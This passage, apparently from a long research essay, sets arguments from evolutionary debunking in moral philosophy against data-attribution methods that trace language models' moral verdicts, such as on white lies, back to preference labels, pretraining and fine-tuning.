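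5. Therefore, realists cannot give a satisfactory account of how selection relates to truths about value.

Street supports the first premise by comparing the values people have with others they might have had. Across cultures, people tend to think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favors. She argues that natural selection acted mostly on simpler tendencies, like a bird's urge to feed its young, and that these tendencies then influenced our considered judgments. If we had evolved to be more like lions, males might often feel that they should kill offspring that weren't their own, and our considered moral judgments would presumably be very different.

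Street says that if natural selection has no relation to the truth about value, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. Critics might answer that people can correct their values by reasoning. She replies that such reasoning only tests some evaluative judgments against others, so if selection has contaminated all of them, the ones we reason with are contaminated too.

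Street's alternative to truth-tracking is the adaptive link account. The judgment that we should return favors helped our ancestors by getting them to return favors, much as a reflex helps by pulling a hand away from a hot surface. This explanation works whether or not the judgment is true. Street considers it simpler and clearer than the realist's, and better at explaining why people hold these particular values. She finds it implausible to conclude that our values are unjustified, and takes that as a reason to reject realism.

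Richard Joyce does reach a skeptical conclusion, though only about moral judgments. Harvard's *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a lecture handout, reconstructs his argument in five steps:

1. We evolved to make moral judgments because they improved our ancestors' reproductive fitness.
2. Moral judgments would have improved their fitness even if the judgments had not been true.
3. So we would have evolved to make them even if they had not been true.
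4. So we evolved to make them irrespective of their truth.
5. So our moral judgments are unjustified.

Without the second step, the argument would also undermine mathematical beliefs, since the ability to do arithmetic presumably helped our ancestors survive too. To justify the last step, Joyce describes John, who is paranoid about Sally and would think she meant him harm whatever she did, so his suspicion gives nobody any reason to think that she is hostile.

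Joyce's 2006 book *The Evolution of Morality*, quoted in Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, uses a different comparison. If you discovered that someone had once slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo, you should no longer be sure that he lost, though you shouldn't conclude that he won. Sinclair notes that this pill produces a particular belief, while Joyce's account of evolution explains why humans can make moral judgments but not why they make any particular one. Joyce answers with another pill, which makes people form beliefs about Napoleon in general but leaves the content of those beliefs to random triggers in their surroundings. He thinks these beliefs would be just as doubtful.

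### What a training record could add

A training record could contribute most to the causal premise of a debunking argument, which is largely speculative for humans. *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism* observes that debunkers traditionally rely on a "how-possibly" story, an account of how our moral faculties might have arisen. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on the specific hypotheses that Street and Joyce put forward. A developer with a model's training data doesn't need to rely on this kind of speculation.

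Still, a leave-one-out effect wouldn't establish the causal premise, because it is the same sort of fact as the one about Einstein's musical talent. A grammar textbook might change the model's verdict on white lies by improving how the model handles the word "not", which would be no reason to distrust the verdict. A debunker would need evidence that the bad influence keeps a better one from affecting the verdict. An experiment might show, for example, that training on raters' preference for agreeable replies makes the model answer "not wrong" no matter how much the lie harms the friend.

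A training record alone cannot establish the epistemic premise, that the influence on a verdict is off track. Suppose the record shows that the raters preferred shorter replies. Few people think the length of a reply affects whether lying is wrong, so it is easy to call this influence off track. Now suppose the raters preferred kinder replies. Someone who thinks kindness matters most between friends would say the raters were responding to a moral reason, while someone who thinks every lie is wrong would say they were introducing a bias. These two people would disagree about whether the same record debunks the verdict because they disagree about morality.

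Kahane argues that debunkers also need to assume objectivism, the view that moral truth doesn't depend on our attitudes. If moral truth does depend on them, there is no independent truth for an off-track process to miss. Sinclair thinks debunkers need only assume that moral judgments are the sort of thing that can be justified, which some philosophers who reject objectivism accept.

A debunking argument can also undermine views that the debunker wants to keep. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, suggests that people may hold their views on abortion and euthanasia because they grew up in a society that Christianity had dominated for two thousand years. Kahane points out that Nietzsche would have said the same about Singer's utilitarianism. A developer could face this problem if it dismissed "not wrong" as a product of agreeable raters and retrained the model on a strict code of honesty so that it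 answered "wrong". The new verdict would have an equally traceable cause, so the developer would have to explain why the code is a better guide than the raters were. The training text also rests on human intuitions whose justification is uncertain, so a model trained on it would probably inherit whatever problem Street and Joyce have found in those intuitions.

### Independent reasons to expect error

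In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. Years later he realized that Oxford philosophers of his generation mostly accepted the distinction between analytic statements (true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones, while those from Harvard mostly rejected it. Both groups had heard the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound. But everyone's beliefs have causes like this, and if such causes always undermined a belief, hardly any beliefs would be rational.

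White doubts that irrelevant influences undermine beliefs at all. As Vavova presents his view, Cohen's discovery is troubling only because it shows that other intelligent philosophers disagree with Cohen, or would. White also rejects the demand for an independent reason to trust our own reasoning. He thinks this demand leads to a very general skepticism, so we must sometimes be entitled to trust our reasoning without one.

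Vavova replies that an origin can be worrying even if nobody disagrees. A dictator might brainwash an entire population, and the people's agreement wouldn't make their beliefs more trustworthy. To separate harmful influences from harmless ones, she imagines an experiment in which you watch a video and then read data on whether pet therapy helps elderly patients. You find the data compelling. Afterward, the researchers tell you that half of the participants watched a version of the video with hidden cues that made them find the data compelling whatever its merits. They won't say which half you were in.

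You should now be less confident, because there is a 50 percent chance that you misread the data. The researchers might also have been primed, as anyone might, but they have no evidence of it. Vavova's principle is that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. "Independent" means that you set aside the belief and your arguments for it. You therefore can't argue that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must have read the data correctly.

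Vavova rejects the stronger principle that you should revise a belief unless you have independent reason to think you are *not* mistaken. Nobody could satisfy it for all their beliefs at once, since there would be nothing left to reason from. White raises this concern about skepticism, and Vavova's weaker principle avoids it.

Her principle gives sensible results for language models. Suppose a developer has released two versions of a model, one of them trained with raters who rewarded agreement whatever the question, and doesn't know which version a user has been consulting. The user is in the same position as the participant in the experiment, and should trust the verdict on the scarf less. Learning only that the verdict came from preference labels would not give the user a reason to trust it less, because every verdict comes from something in training.

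A user who doubts a model's moral judgments can check them against her own moral views and those of people she trusts. A reader of Street's argument has no such check, because the argument calls all human values into question. The user's check isn't fully independent of the model, though, since those views come from much the same culture as its training text.

### Third-factor replies

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, holds that the strongest challenge to realism is to explain why our normative beliefs correlate with independent normative truths. Two things can correlate without either causing the other if a third factor is connected to both. Enoch's third factor is survival, which he assumes is at least somewhat good. Natural selection pushed our ancestors toward beliefs that helped them survive, so, on that assumption, it also tended to push them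 toward true beliefs about what is good.

According to Harvard's handout, Robert Nozick gave a similar reply, directed at the second step of Joyce's argument. If the features that make helpful behavior good for reproduction also make it morally required, then moral judgments would not have been as useful if they had been false.

Harm could explain both why some lies are wrong and why a language model's training corpus so often condemns them. People who lose their savings because a friend falsely praised their business plan are more likely to write about it angrily than people whose friend falsely praised their scarf. If harm is what makes a lie wrong, a model trained only to predict this text could get many moral verdicts right, even though nobody had checked whether they were true. *Tracking the Moral Truth* argues similarly that even if natural selection did not track moral truth, the organisms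 it produced could have become able to track it.

One objection to these replies is that they assume a moral claim, such as that survival is good, when moral claims are what the debunker doubts. Sinclair defends a limited use of such assumptions. The debunker claims that an evolutionary explanation makes moral judgments insensitive to the truth. To show that this doesn't follow, a critic needs only one possible case in which the explanation holds and the judgment is sensitive to the truth, and describing such a case requires some assumption about what is right or wrong. This seems correct, but it only blocks the debunker's argument. It doesn't help a user who wonders whether harm is all that matters in lying to hear that the model is reliable if harm is all that matters.

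### How an origin could vindicate a belief

A vindicating explanation of a belief also needs a causal premise, along with the claim that the process that produced the belief tracks the truth. Sinclair's example is our judgments about ordinary objects such as boulders. Humans plausibly evolved the ability to make these judgments partly because it let them know where boulders were. Kahane's example is Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century philosopher who had more confidence in beliefs that people form naturally, before they can reason or be taught. This was sensible if a good and all-knowing God had designed human nature, but natural selection does not guarantee that such beliefs are reliable.

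Derek Parfit thought that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude usually neither supports nor undermines it. His one exception was that if everyone would have an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that everyone has it is no evidence that it is justified. Kahane thinks Parfit concedes too little, because for attitudes that rest only on intuition there may be no other evidence.

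Bernard Williams offered a different kind of vindication, for honesty, in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). He imagined a simple society whose members depend on each other for information because nobody can be everywhere at once. They need each other to be careful in forming beliefs and sincere in reporting them, and these habits are stable only if people value them for their own sake. Matthieu Queloz developed this approach in *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (2021), which explains ideas by the practical needs they serve. Amia Srinivasan has argued that genealogies can examine what our ways of representing the world do, as well as whether they are accurate.

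Williams's story gives people a reason to go on valuing truthfulness, but it doesn't settle whether a particular lie is wrong. A society could probably share all the information it needs whether it allowed or condemned lies about scarves. A developer might similarly defend a rule that its model must never tell white lies, on the grounds that users need to be able to rely on what it tells them. That would be a good argument for the rule, but it would leave open whether a person who tells such a lie to a friend does anything wrong.

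### Three tests of a good origin

Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether a process tracks the truth, and these tests can disagree about the same verdict. To compare them, we can assume that lying to spare a friend's feelings is wrong if she stands to lose something important by believing the lie, and not wrong otherwise. The verdict "not wrong" is then true of the lie about the scarf and false of the lie about the business plan.

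The sensitivity test is whether the judgment would have been different if it had been false. Paranoid John fails it because he would suspect Sally even if she meant him no harm. The lie about the scarf would have been wrong if, for example, the friend were about to spend her savings on a business selling such scarves, so a model passes if it would have answered "wrong" in that case.

Sinclair uses this kind of reasoning against Joyce. In his example, he judges that Jones acts wrongly in torturing someone, partly because the torture causes unwanted agony. If Jones's act hadn't been wrong, it wouldn't have caused such agony, and Sinclair wouldn't have condemned it. His judgment is therefore sensitive, even if evolution explains why he can make moral judgments at all. He also doubts that justification requires sensitivity, since a false belief can be justified but is never sensitive.

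The sensitivity test is harder to apply to basic moral principles. Many philosophers think these are necessarily true, in which case it may make no sense to ask what anyone would believe if they were false. The test works better on verdicts about particular cases, because the facts of a case can change while the principle stays the same.

Safety concerns how easily the process could have led to a false belief. A verdict on the scarf is safe if it didn't depend on luck, meaning that small differences in the question or the training wouldn't have produced an error. If half of all models trained on the same data judged the lie to be wrong, a correct verdict from any one model would look lucky. But this depends on how we describe the process. If the process is "training on this data", it often produces errors, but if it is "considering what the friend stands to lose", it might rarely do so, even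 if only some training runs produce a model that works this way. Philosophers don't agree on a rule for choosing between such descriptions.

A judgment passes a test of explanatory connection if the facts that make it true help to explain why someone makes it. Sinclair shows that a simple version of this test is too strict. We are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, but tomorrow's sunrise doesn't explain why we believe it. The explanation also needn't use the same terms as the judgment. Someone may believe that the water in her pipes has frozen because the H₂O in them has frozen, and this connection is good enough because water is H₂O. In the same way, an explanation of a moral verdict could cite the friend's potential losses without using the word "wrong". Turri's account of believing for a reason adds that the reason must cause the belief in the right way, not by a fluke.

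The three imaginary models below all give the correct verdict on the scarf.

| Why the model answers "not wrong" | Sensitive? | Safe? | Explanatory connection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learned the saying "white lies are harmless" and applies it to any kind lie | No: it would excuse the lie about the business plan too | Arguably: almost any corpus contains the saying, and lies about scarves rarely cost much | Indirect at best: people may have adopted the saying because they noticed that such lies did no harm |
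| It answers "wrong" only when the question mentions money | Yes, if money is what the friend would most likely have lost | No: it would excuse a lie that endangered her health | No: it responds to a word that often accompanies a loss |
| It considers what the friend stands to lose, but few training runs produce a model that does | Yes | Depends on how we describe the process | Yes |

The model that responds to money shows why sensitivity isn't enough. In ordinary cases it seems to respond to the friend's losses, because people who describe harmful lies usually mention the money lost. It goes wrong when she could lose something other than money. People are most likely to want moral advice about unusual situations, where such shortcuts tend to fail, so an explanatory connection is probably the most useful of these properties for a verdict to have. It is also the hardest to establish from the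 outside. Whether attribution could help depends on what a traced source can reveal about how the model uses the facts of a case.

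## Whether preference labels can be identified as the source

Preference labels look like the best place to search for the source of a model's verdict on white lies, if that source can be found. OLMo 2 7B was trained on about 378,000 preference pairs, while a pretraining corpus can contain billions of documents. Developers also choose the pairs to change behavior, and a choice between two replies is closer to a verdict than a web page is. But pretraining comes first, so a label might only bring out a leaning the model already had.

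### How one label gets a score

Developers often use preference labels to train a reward model, a network that gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r_\theta(x,y)$. The number should be higher for replies that raters prefer. If a rater chose reply $y_w$ over reply $y_l$, the loss on that label is

$$\ell(\theta) = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

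Here $m$ is the reward model's score for the reply the rater chose minus its score for the other reply, and $\sigma(m)$ is the probability the model assigns to the rater's choice. Suppose a rater preferred a lenient reply about white lies to a stern one, and the reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5. The margin is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

The influence score for the label comes from putting this loss into the general influence formula. Its gradient is $-(1-\sigma(m))\nabla_\theta m$, so the influence on a quantity $f$ is

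$$\mathcal{I}_f = (1-\sigma(m))\,\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_w) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $H$ is now the Hessian of the average preference loss.

The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ is small when the reward model already scores the rater's preferred reply well above the other, so labels the model predicted poorly have more influence on training. Subtracting one reply's gradient from the other's cancels most of what the replies have in common. If both replies excuse the lie and one is shorter, the label mainly affects the reward for length, whatever the rater thought about lying.

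The formula also shows why swapping a label should have a larger effect than deleting it. Deleting the label changes the total gradient by $(1-\sigma(m))\nabla_\theta m$. Swapping it removes the old label and adds the opposite one, which together change the gradient by $\nabla_\theta m$. In the example, the estimated effect of swapping is 1/0.27, or about 3.7, times that of deleting.

A reward model only scores replies, so the labels it is trained on affect the assistant through a later round of reinforcement learning, which this influence score leaves out. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. It replaces $r_\theta(x,y)$ with a multiple of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, which compares the reply's probability under the model being trained with its probability under the model before DPO. The same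 derivation then gives a label's influence on the language model itself.

### Finding biased labels

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such scores can find bad labels. The researchers took 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped either 6.56 percent of the labels to favor longer replies or 4.17 percent to favor flattering ones. They then trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B. For $f$ they used the loss on a validation set, a small separate set of pairs with trusted labels. They flagged labels with high positive scores as suspect because such labels raise that loss.

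The measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen untouched one. Guessing would give 0.5. Influence scores reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for other methods that rank labels by a score, such as the reward model's own uncertainty. Influence scores also did better than asking GPT-4o which reply was more helpful, by 5.3 percent for length and 14.8 percent for flattery at the same rate of false alarms.

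With an AUC of 0.711, the method ranks an untouched label as more suspect than a flipped one almost three times in ten, so it gives good evidence about a large set of labels but weak evidence about any one of them. Some of the untouched labels were probably already wrong, which would make the method look worse than it is. When Min and colleagues applied it to the original data, people who checked the 100 most suspect labels judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. They judged 13 of 100 random labels wrong.

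This result is impressive for finding errors, but it is less direct evidence about the source of a behavior, because a label can be wrong without having had much effect on the reward model. Min and colleagues corrected some of the suspect labels and retrained, and accuracy improved. However, they measured accuracy on the same kind of validation set they had used to pick out the labels, so an improvement was to be expected.

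### Choosing which verdicts count as good

The validation set determines what counts as a bad label. To detect a bias toward length, Min and colleagues used 2,629 pairs in which the better reply was also concise. To detect flattery, they used 171 pairs in which the better reply was helpful and objective. As few as 50 pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. When the validation set came from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.620.

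People broadly agree that a reply isn't better just for being longer, but they disagree about white lies. A developer who thinks such lies are wrong would fill the validation set with pairs in which the better reply condemns them, and the training labels that rewarded lenient replies would look harmful. A developer with the opposite view could use the same pairs with the labels reversed. For a single validation pair, this exactly reverses the ranking of the training labels, because the gradients of the two validation losses point in opposite directions. The two developers would call different labels biased and blame different raters for them.

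Deciding what counts as flattery also involves a moral judgment. Someone who regards praise for an ugly scarf as tact will put different pairs in the validation set from someone who regards it as dishonesty.

Min and colleagues also simulated an expert who labels a few pairs and a non-expert who labels many. Influence scores computed on the expert's pairs helped the non-expert adjust the weight given to qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and agreement between the two rose by 15.8 percent. This could work for moral questions too, but someone would have to decide who counts as the expert.

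A researcher who only wants to know where a verdict came from can avoid this choice. For a reward model, $f$ can be the reward for "wrong" minus the reward for "not wrong", and for a language model it can be the verdict score. The ranking then doesn't depend on which answer the researcher believes. It shows which labels pushed the model toward each answer, but not which labels were mistakes.

### Removing labels from a real model

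*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, traced a behavior that nobody had planted. Xiao and Aranguri noticed that OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests before DPO but often complied afterward if the request included a formatting instruction. They wanted to know which of the 378,000 preference pairs were responsible.

They compared patterns of activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text:

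1. For 150 prompts that showed the behavior, they took the model as it was before DPO and recorded its average activations on the reply given after DPO and on the reply given before. They subtracted the second from the first and averaged the differences into a single vector, the probe.
2. For each preference pair, they subtracted the activations on the rejected reply from those on the accepted one.
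3. They ranked the pairs by how closely the direction of this difference matched the direction of the probe.

Adding the probe to the pre-DPO model's activations tested whether it captured this behavior in particular. Harmful compliance rose on requests with a format instruction and hardly changed on the same requests without one, as expected if it did.

Xiao and Aranguri then edited the data and repeated the DPO training. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8 percent of the total, reduced harmful compliance on 120 new prompts by 63 percent. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead reduced it by 78 percent, with a small loss in mathematical ability. The larger effect of swapping fits the derivation above.

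Once the probe existed, using it to rank the full dataset took about 12 hours on an H100 GPU and cost $30. A gradient method took 128 hours and cost $320, and having GPT-5-mini rate how toxic each reply was cost $500. The probe gave the largest reduction when 30,000 pairs were removed, but the other two methods did better at the smallest size tested, possibly because they were better at finding the few most important pairs. The gradient method had learned from only a 5 percent sample of the data and was not EK-FAC, so its result is weak evidence of how well the best influence functions would work.

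The retraining makes this some of the strongest evidence that preference labels can be the source of a behavior. It applies to groups of preference pairs, since the smallest removals involved thousands of them. It also concerns a behavior that appeared during DPO. The probe is built from the difference between the model's replies before and after DPO, so it couldn't be built if the model excused white lies just as readily before as after.

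### Labels that came from other models

The 84 percent reduction that Goodfire reports came from a different edit, which dropped every pair that included a reply from any of four language models. Ai2 had collected the replies in these pairs from 20 models, and GPT-4o had graded them. The highest-graded reply became the accepted one, and the rejected one was a random choice from the rest. Xiao and Aranguri selected the four models whose accepted replies appeared most often among the top-ranked pairs.

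Removing the four models' replies probably deleted far more data than removing a list of 30,000 pairs would, although naming four models looks like a more precise diagnosis. If the 20 models had contributed equally, about 37 percent of pairs would have included at least one of the four. Each ranking method also picked a different set of four models. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that measured closeness to any one of the 150 examples instead of to their average. Dropping these models' replies works, but that isn't enough to conclude that these four models caused the behavior.

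The preference labels in this Ai2 dataset are GPT-4o's grades of text from another model, not a person's moral judgments. Both models had training data of their own. If a model learned from these labels to excuse white lies, tracing that tendency to its source would require examining GPT-4o's training, which outside researchers can't do.

### Why comparing activations can work

Comparing activations may seem unrelated to influence functions, since it involves no retraining and no gradients. *Concept Influence* derives the connection. Its method starts with a vector $\mathbf{v}$ in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as flattery, and uses the strength of the activations along $\mathbf{v}$ as the query. This gives an ordinary influence function with a different $f$. Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, and then ignoring how the parameters of earlier layers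 affect the activations, leaves a score that is roughly proportional to

$$\mathbf{v}^{\top}\big[\mathbf{a}(x,y_{\text{train}}) - \mathbf{a}(x,y_{\text{model}})\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ stands for the activations, $y_{\text{train}}$ is the reply in the training data, and $y_{\text{model}}$ is the reply the model would have given anyway. An example scores highly if its reply shows more of the trait than the model's own reply does. Goodfire used a version of this score for preference pairs, with the rejected reply in place of the model's own.

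An even faster version drops the model's own reply and uses only $\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{a}(x,y_{\text{train}})$. On 1,000 examples, this took 57 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for the version above and about 1,160 seconds for a full influence function. But it can give a high score to an example even when training on it would add nothing because the model already replies that way.

The shortcuts work best when the training data resembles the situations in which the trait appears. *Concept Influence* fine-tuned models on mixtures of ordinary and harmful examples, removed the top-ranked examples and retrained. When the harmful examples were bad medical advice or extreme opinions, the shortcuts predicted which examples made the model more malicious in general better than standard influence functions did. When the harmful examples were math mistakes, the shortcut that needed the least compute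 sometimes failed completely. The full method, which uses gradients and curvature, did best on every dataset.

A label that makes a model excuse white lies might belong to a pair about wedding toasts or product reviews, so the full gradient method seems safer than the shortcuts for moral verdicts. *Concept Influence* found that scores from the two families of methods correlated only moderately and seem to measure different things. The gradient methods estimate what would happen if the training data changed, while the shortcuts measure resemblance to a trait. A shortcut's top-ranked labels therefore need to be tested in a retraining experiment before anyone treats them as causes.

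### What a label can record

Even if a group of labels did cause the lenient verdict, the raters may not have approved of white lies. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its raters express. A dataset can measure a preference about white lies only if some of its pairs contain replies that differ on the subject. If both replies excuse the lie, the rater's choice between them can't show what the rater thinks of it.

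Movva and colleagues measured how the replies in a pair differ by turning each reply into a vector representing its meaning and subtracting one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks such vectors down into a few recognizable features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen, holding length constant. With about four features per pair, they recovered 67 percent of a reward model's advantage over guessing.

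They applied this to seven datasets and found many conflicting preferences. On LMArena, a website where users vote between two models' replies, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred replies that turned down violent or illegal requests. In PRISM, which has many conversations about contested issues, raters disliked replies that asserted definite opinions, but they disliked even more the replies that declined to take any view. A developer who mixed these datasets would train a model on contradictory preferences about how to answer moral questions.

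In a dataset called Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 points. Three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. The raters apparently disliked the digression, but a model trained on these labels could learn to disfavor sustainability itself. Similarly, if raters rejected sermons about honesty because the user only wanted help with a thank-you note, a model trained on their labels could learn to excuse lying.

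Movva and colleagues note that their features correlate with raters' choices and may not have caused them. This matters less for tracing a model's behavior, because a model can learn a correlation whatever caused it. They also flipped up to 1,000 LMArena labels, chosen because raters had preferred unsafe content to a refusal. This raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent, and did not significantly lower its other scores. A small group of labels can therefore strongly affect a reward model when the two replies being compared differ sharply on the point in question.

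### The same labels with different effects

In many preference datasets, the replies hardly differ in the values they express. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They asked the models 550 questions about 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

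Supervised fine-tuning had the larger effect, mostly early in training. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its probability of a neutral reply about immigration by 0.38, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written instructions, barely raised the probability of a neutral reply but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither was meant to teach a view on immigration.

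Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training on two popular datasets changed little, because the accepted and rejected replies differed mainly in style. This somewhat understates the change, since one algorithm raised support on climate change by 0.27. The research post *Where do LLM values come from* reports large shifts during preference training in an Olmo model, perhaps because that model's preference data had stronger contrasts. The general pattern still makes sense, because a preference label can't do much to change a model's verdict if both replies give the same one.

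To test this, Bhatia and colleagues wrote their own preference data, with one supportive and one opposed reply to each of 9,453 prompts. They used it to train the same small Llama model with three algorithms. When the supportive reply was always the accepted one, the probability of a supportive reply about immigration changed as follows:

| Algorithm | How it limits the effect of a label | Change in support |
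|---|---|---|
| PPO | Trains a reward model, then penalizes the language model for moving away from its fine-tuned version | 0.00 |
| DPO | Compares each reply's probability with its probability under the fine-tuned version | 0.53 |
| SimPO | Makes no such comparison, but mostly stops adjusting once the accepted reply is ahead by a set margin | 0.15 |

The labels were identical in all three cases, so a label's influence does not depend on the label alone. With PPO, a weaker penalty also allowed larger changes. A claim that certain labels are the source of a verdict is therefore incomplete unless it includes the algorithm and its settings.

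A model's preferences can also come from training that preceded the latest preference labels. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, typically answered differently. They varied each group's share of the training answers from 0 to 100 percent. If a model already favored one group, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture removed the preference. DPO on an even mixture left it almost unchanged, and undoing a strong preference took a clear majority of opposing answers. A researcher who examined only the last, evenly mixed set of labels could not explain why the model still favored one group.

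Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models on the answers that models with such preferences gave to other tasks. The smaller models acquired the preferences even though their training data contained no explicit opinion questions. The data had no labels about the topic, so searching for them would not have revealed the source.

### What the base model contributes

Two studies from January 2026 suggest that much of what looks like the effect of labels was already present after pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The same developer had trained two of them, one on each base model, with the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations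 of "Love", and the Llama-based model to "Freedom".

Reward models based on Llama systematically ranked words about achievement, independence, fairness and authority higher than those based on Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about relationships, care, loyalty and sanctity. Christian and colleagues found the split between achievement and relationships in the pretrained models' word probabilities, before any training on preference labels. When they trained new reward models on both families with identical data and settings, the split persisted.

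The comparison shows that preference labels are not the whole source of a reward model's values. The multi-stage influence function of Bao and colleagues would predict this, since a leaning from pretraining should survive wherever later data has little effect, and few preference pairs ask a rater to choose between love and freedom. The comparison can't identify any documents as the source, because the two model families differ in more than their training text. One-word answers are also very different from a judgment about a friend's scarf.

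Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, went further and used no human labels. They had base models, which had only been pretrained, label descriptions of moral situations using an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization. The algorithm starts with a few random labels and keeps revising them, without checking any against human judgments. It favors sets of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others, and it penalizes contradictions.

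The resulting labels agreed with people's at least 81 percent of the time for all four models tested, on a sample of 2,024 everyday judgments from the Norm Bank dataset. Models fine-tuned on their own labels did about as well as models fine-tuned on human labels, and sometimes slightly better. On ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral theory, the models fine-tuned on their own labels matched the others on most tasks. Alizadeh and colleagues also trained a reward model on a base model's labels, and it was nearly as accurate as one trained on human labels.

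The method did worst on utilitarian questions, where the model had to pick the more pleasant of two experiences. Mistral-7B's labels were right 96 percent of the time on commonsense morality but only 60 percent on these questions. Human labels may therefore add more when a question requires comparing outcomes. Both benchmarks are also public and older than the models, so the models could have memorized some of the answers. A label counted as right if it matched the majority of raters, who were mostly English speakers, and a model could learn to predict their judgments from their writing.

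Even with these reservations, the result changes what a high influence score for a label would mean. Suppose a group of human labels raises a model's score for "wrong" on cases of cruelty. The labels contributed to the finished model's judgment, but training on the base model's own labels might have raised the score just as much. If so, the human labels helped bring out a judgment whose content came from pretraining, and the pretraining corpus would better explain why the model condemns cruelty.

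### How to separate the stages

Influence scores can't easily show how much each training stage contributes, because scores from different stages come from different losses and approximations. Removing data and retraining is more reliable but can also mislead. In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini model on 10,000 prompts, with replies written by a finished Gemini model. The fine-tuned model often doubted that the year was really 2026, as the finished model did. This mostly didn't happen when the replies came from other developers' models.

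Replacing only the replies to 734 prompts that involved dates with another model's replies removed the doubts, and using Gemini's replies for only those prompts produced them. Yet dropping the 734 prompts had almost no effect, apparently because the remaining replies conveyed the same habit more weakly. Someone who ran only the removal experiment would have concluded that these examples didn't matter. For preference labels, the equivalent of replacing replies is swapping the labels, which Goodfire also found more effective than removal.

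A proper test would vary pretraining and preference labels independently and measure the verdict score for every combination. Here are some invented scores for the lie about the scarf, where a positive number means the model leans toward "wrong":

| Pretraining corpus | Labels favor lenient replies | Labels favor strict replies |
|---|---|---|
| With advice columns | −1.10 | −0.30 |
| Without advice columns | −0.70 | 0.90 |

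Changing both the labels and the corpus (top left to bottom right) raises the score by 2.00. If the researcher changes the labels first, they account for 0.80 of the rise, or 40 percent. If she changes the corpus first, the labels account for 1.60, or 80 percent. The figures differ because the labels have twice the effect on a model that never saw the advice columns, so neither is the correct one. Asking what share of the verdict came from preference training would make sense only if the labels had the same effect in both rows.

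The experiments by Liu and colleagues come closest to this design. They crossed three base models with eleven mixtures of answers and five sequences of training methods. The sequence had a larger effect than the base model on how much a model exaggerated an imbalance in its data. This exaggeration was on questions that the training data covered, where the base model can have the least influence, so the result does not necessarily contradict that of Christian and colleagues. Neither group asked models for verdicts on particular acts, and the base models in both studies differed in many ways besides the text they were trained on.

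Any such test has to include supervised fine-tuning as a third factor. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compared two production Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and found very similar scores on various safety tests. If moral verdicts follow the same pattern, preference labels would be the wrong place to look for their source in those models. The paper doesn't extend the finding to other model families, and OLMo 2 is a clear exception for at least one behavior.

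Fully open models make most of this feasible. With Olmo's released checkpoints, a researcher can repeat the later stages of training with swapped labels or different demonstrations, without redoing pretraining. Varying the pretraining corpus takes much more compute, so for now it probably requires small models, and their moral judgments may not be worth tracing.

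## What attribution has found on moral questions

Base models can condemn cruelty without any human labels, so they must learn much of their moral judgment from pretraining text. A model that calls white lies harmless might be repeating text that says so. Or it might be generalizing from stories, arguments and advice about how people treat each other, in which case perhaps no document contains that judgment.

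In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched a model's training data for phrases from its moral answers. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) scored whole regions of a pretraining corpus for their influence on performance in tests of social and moral reasoning.

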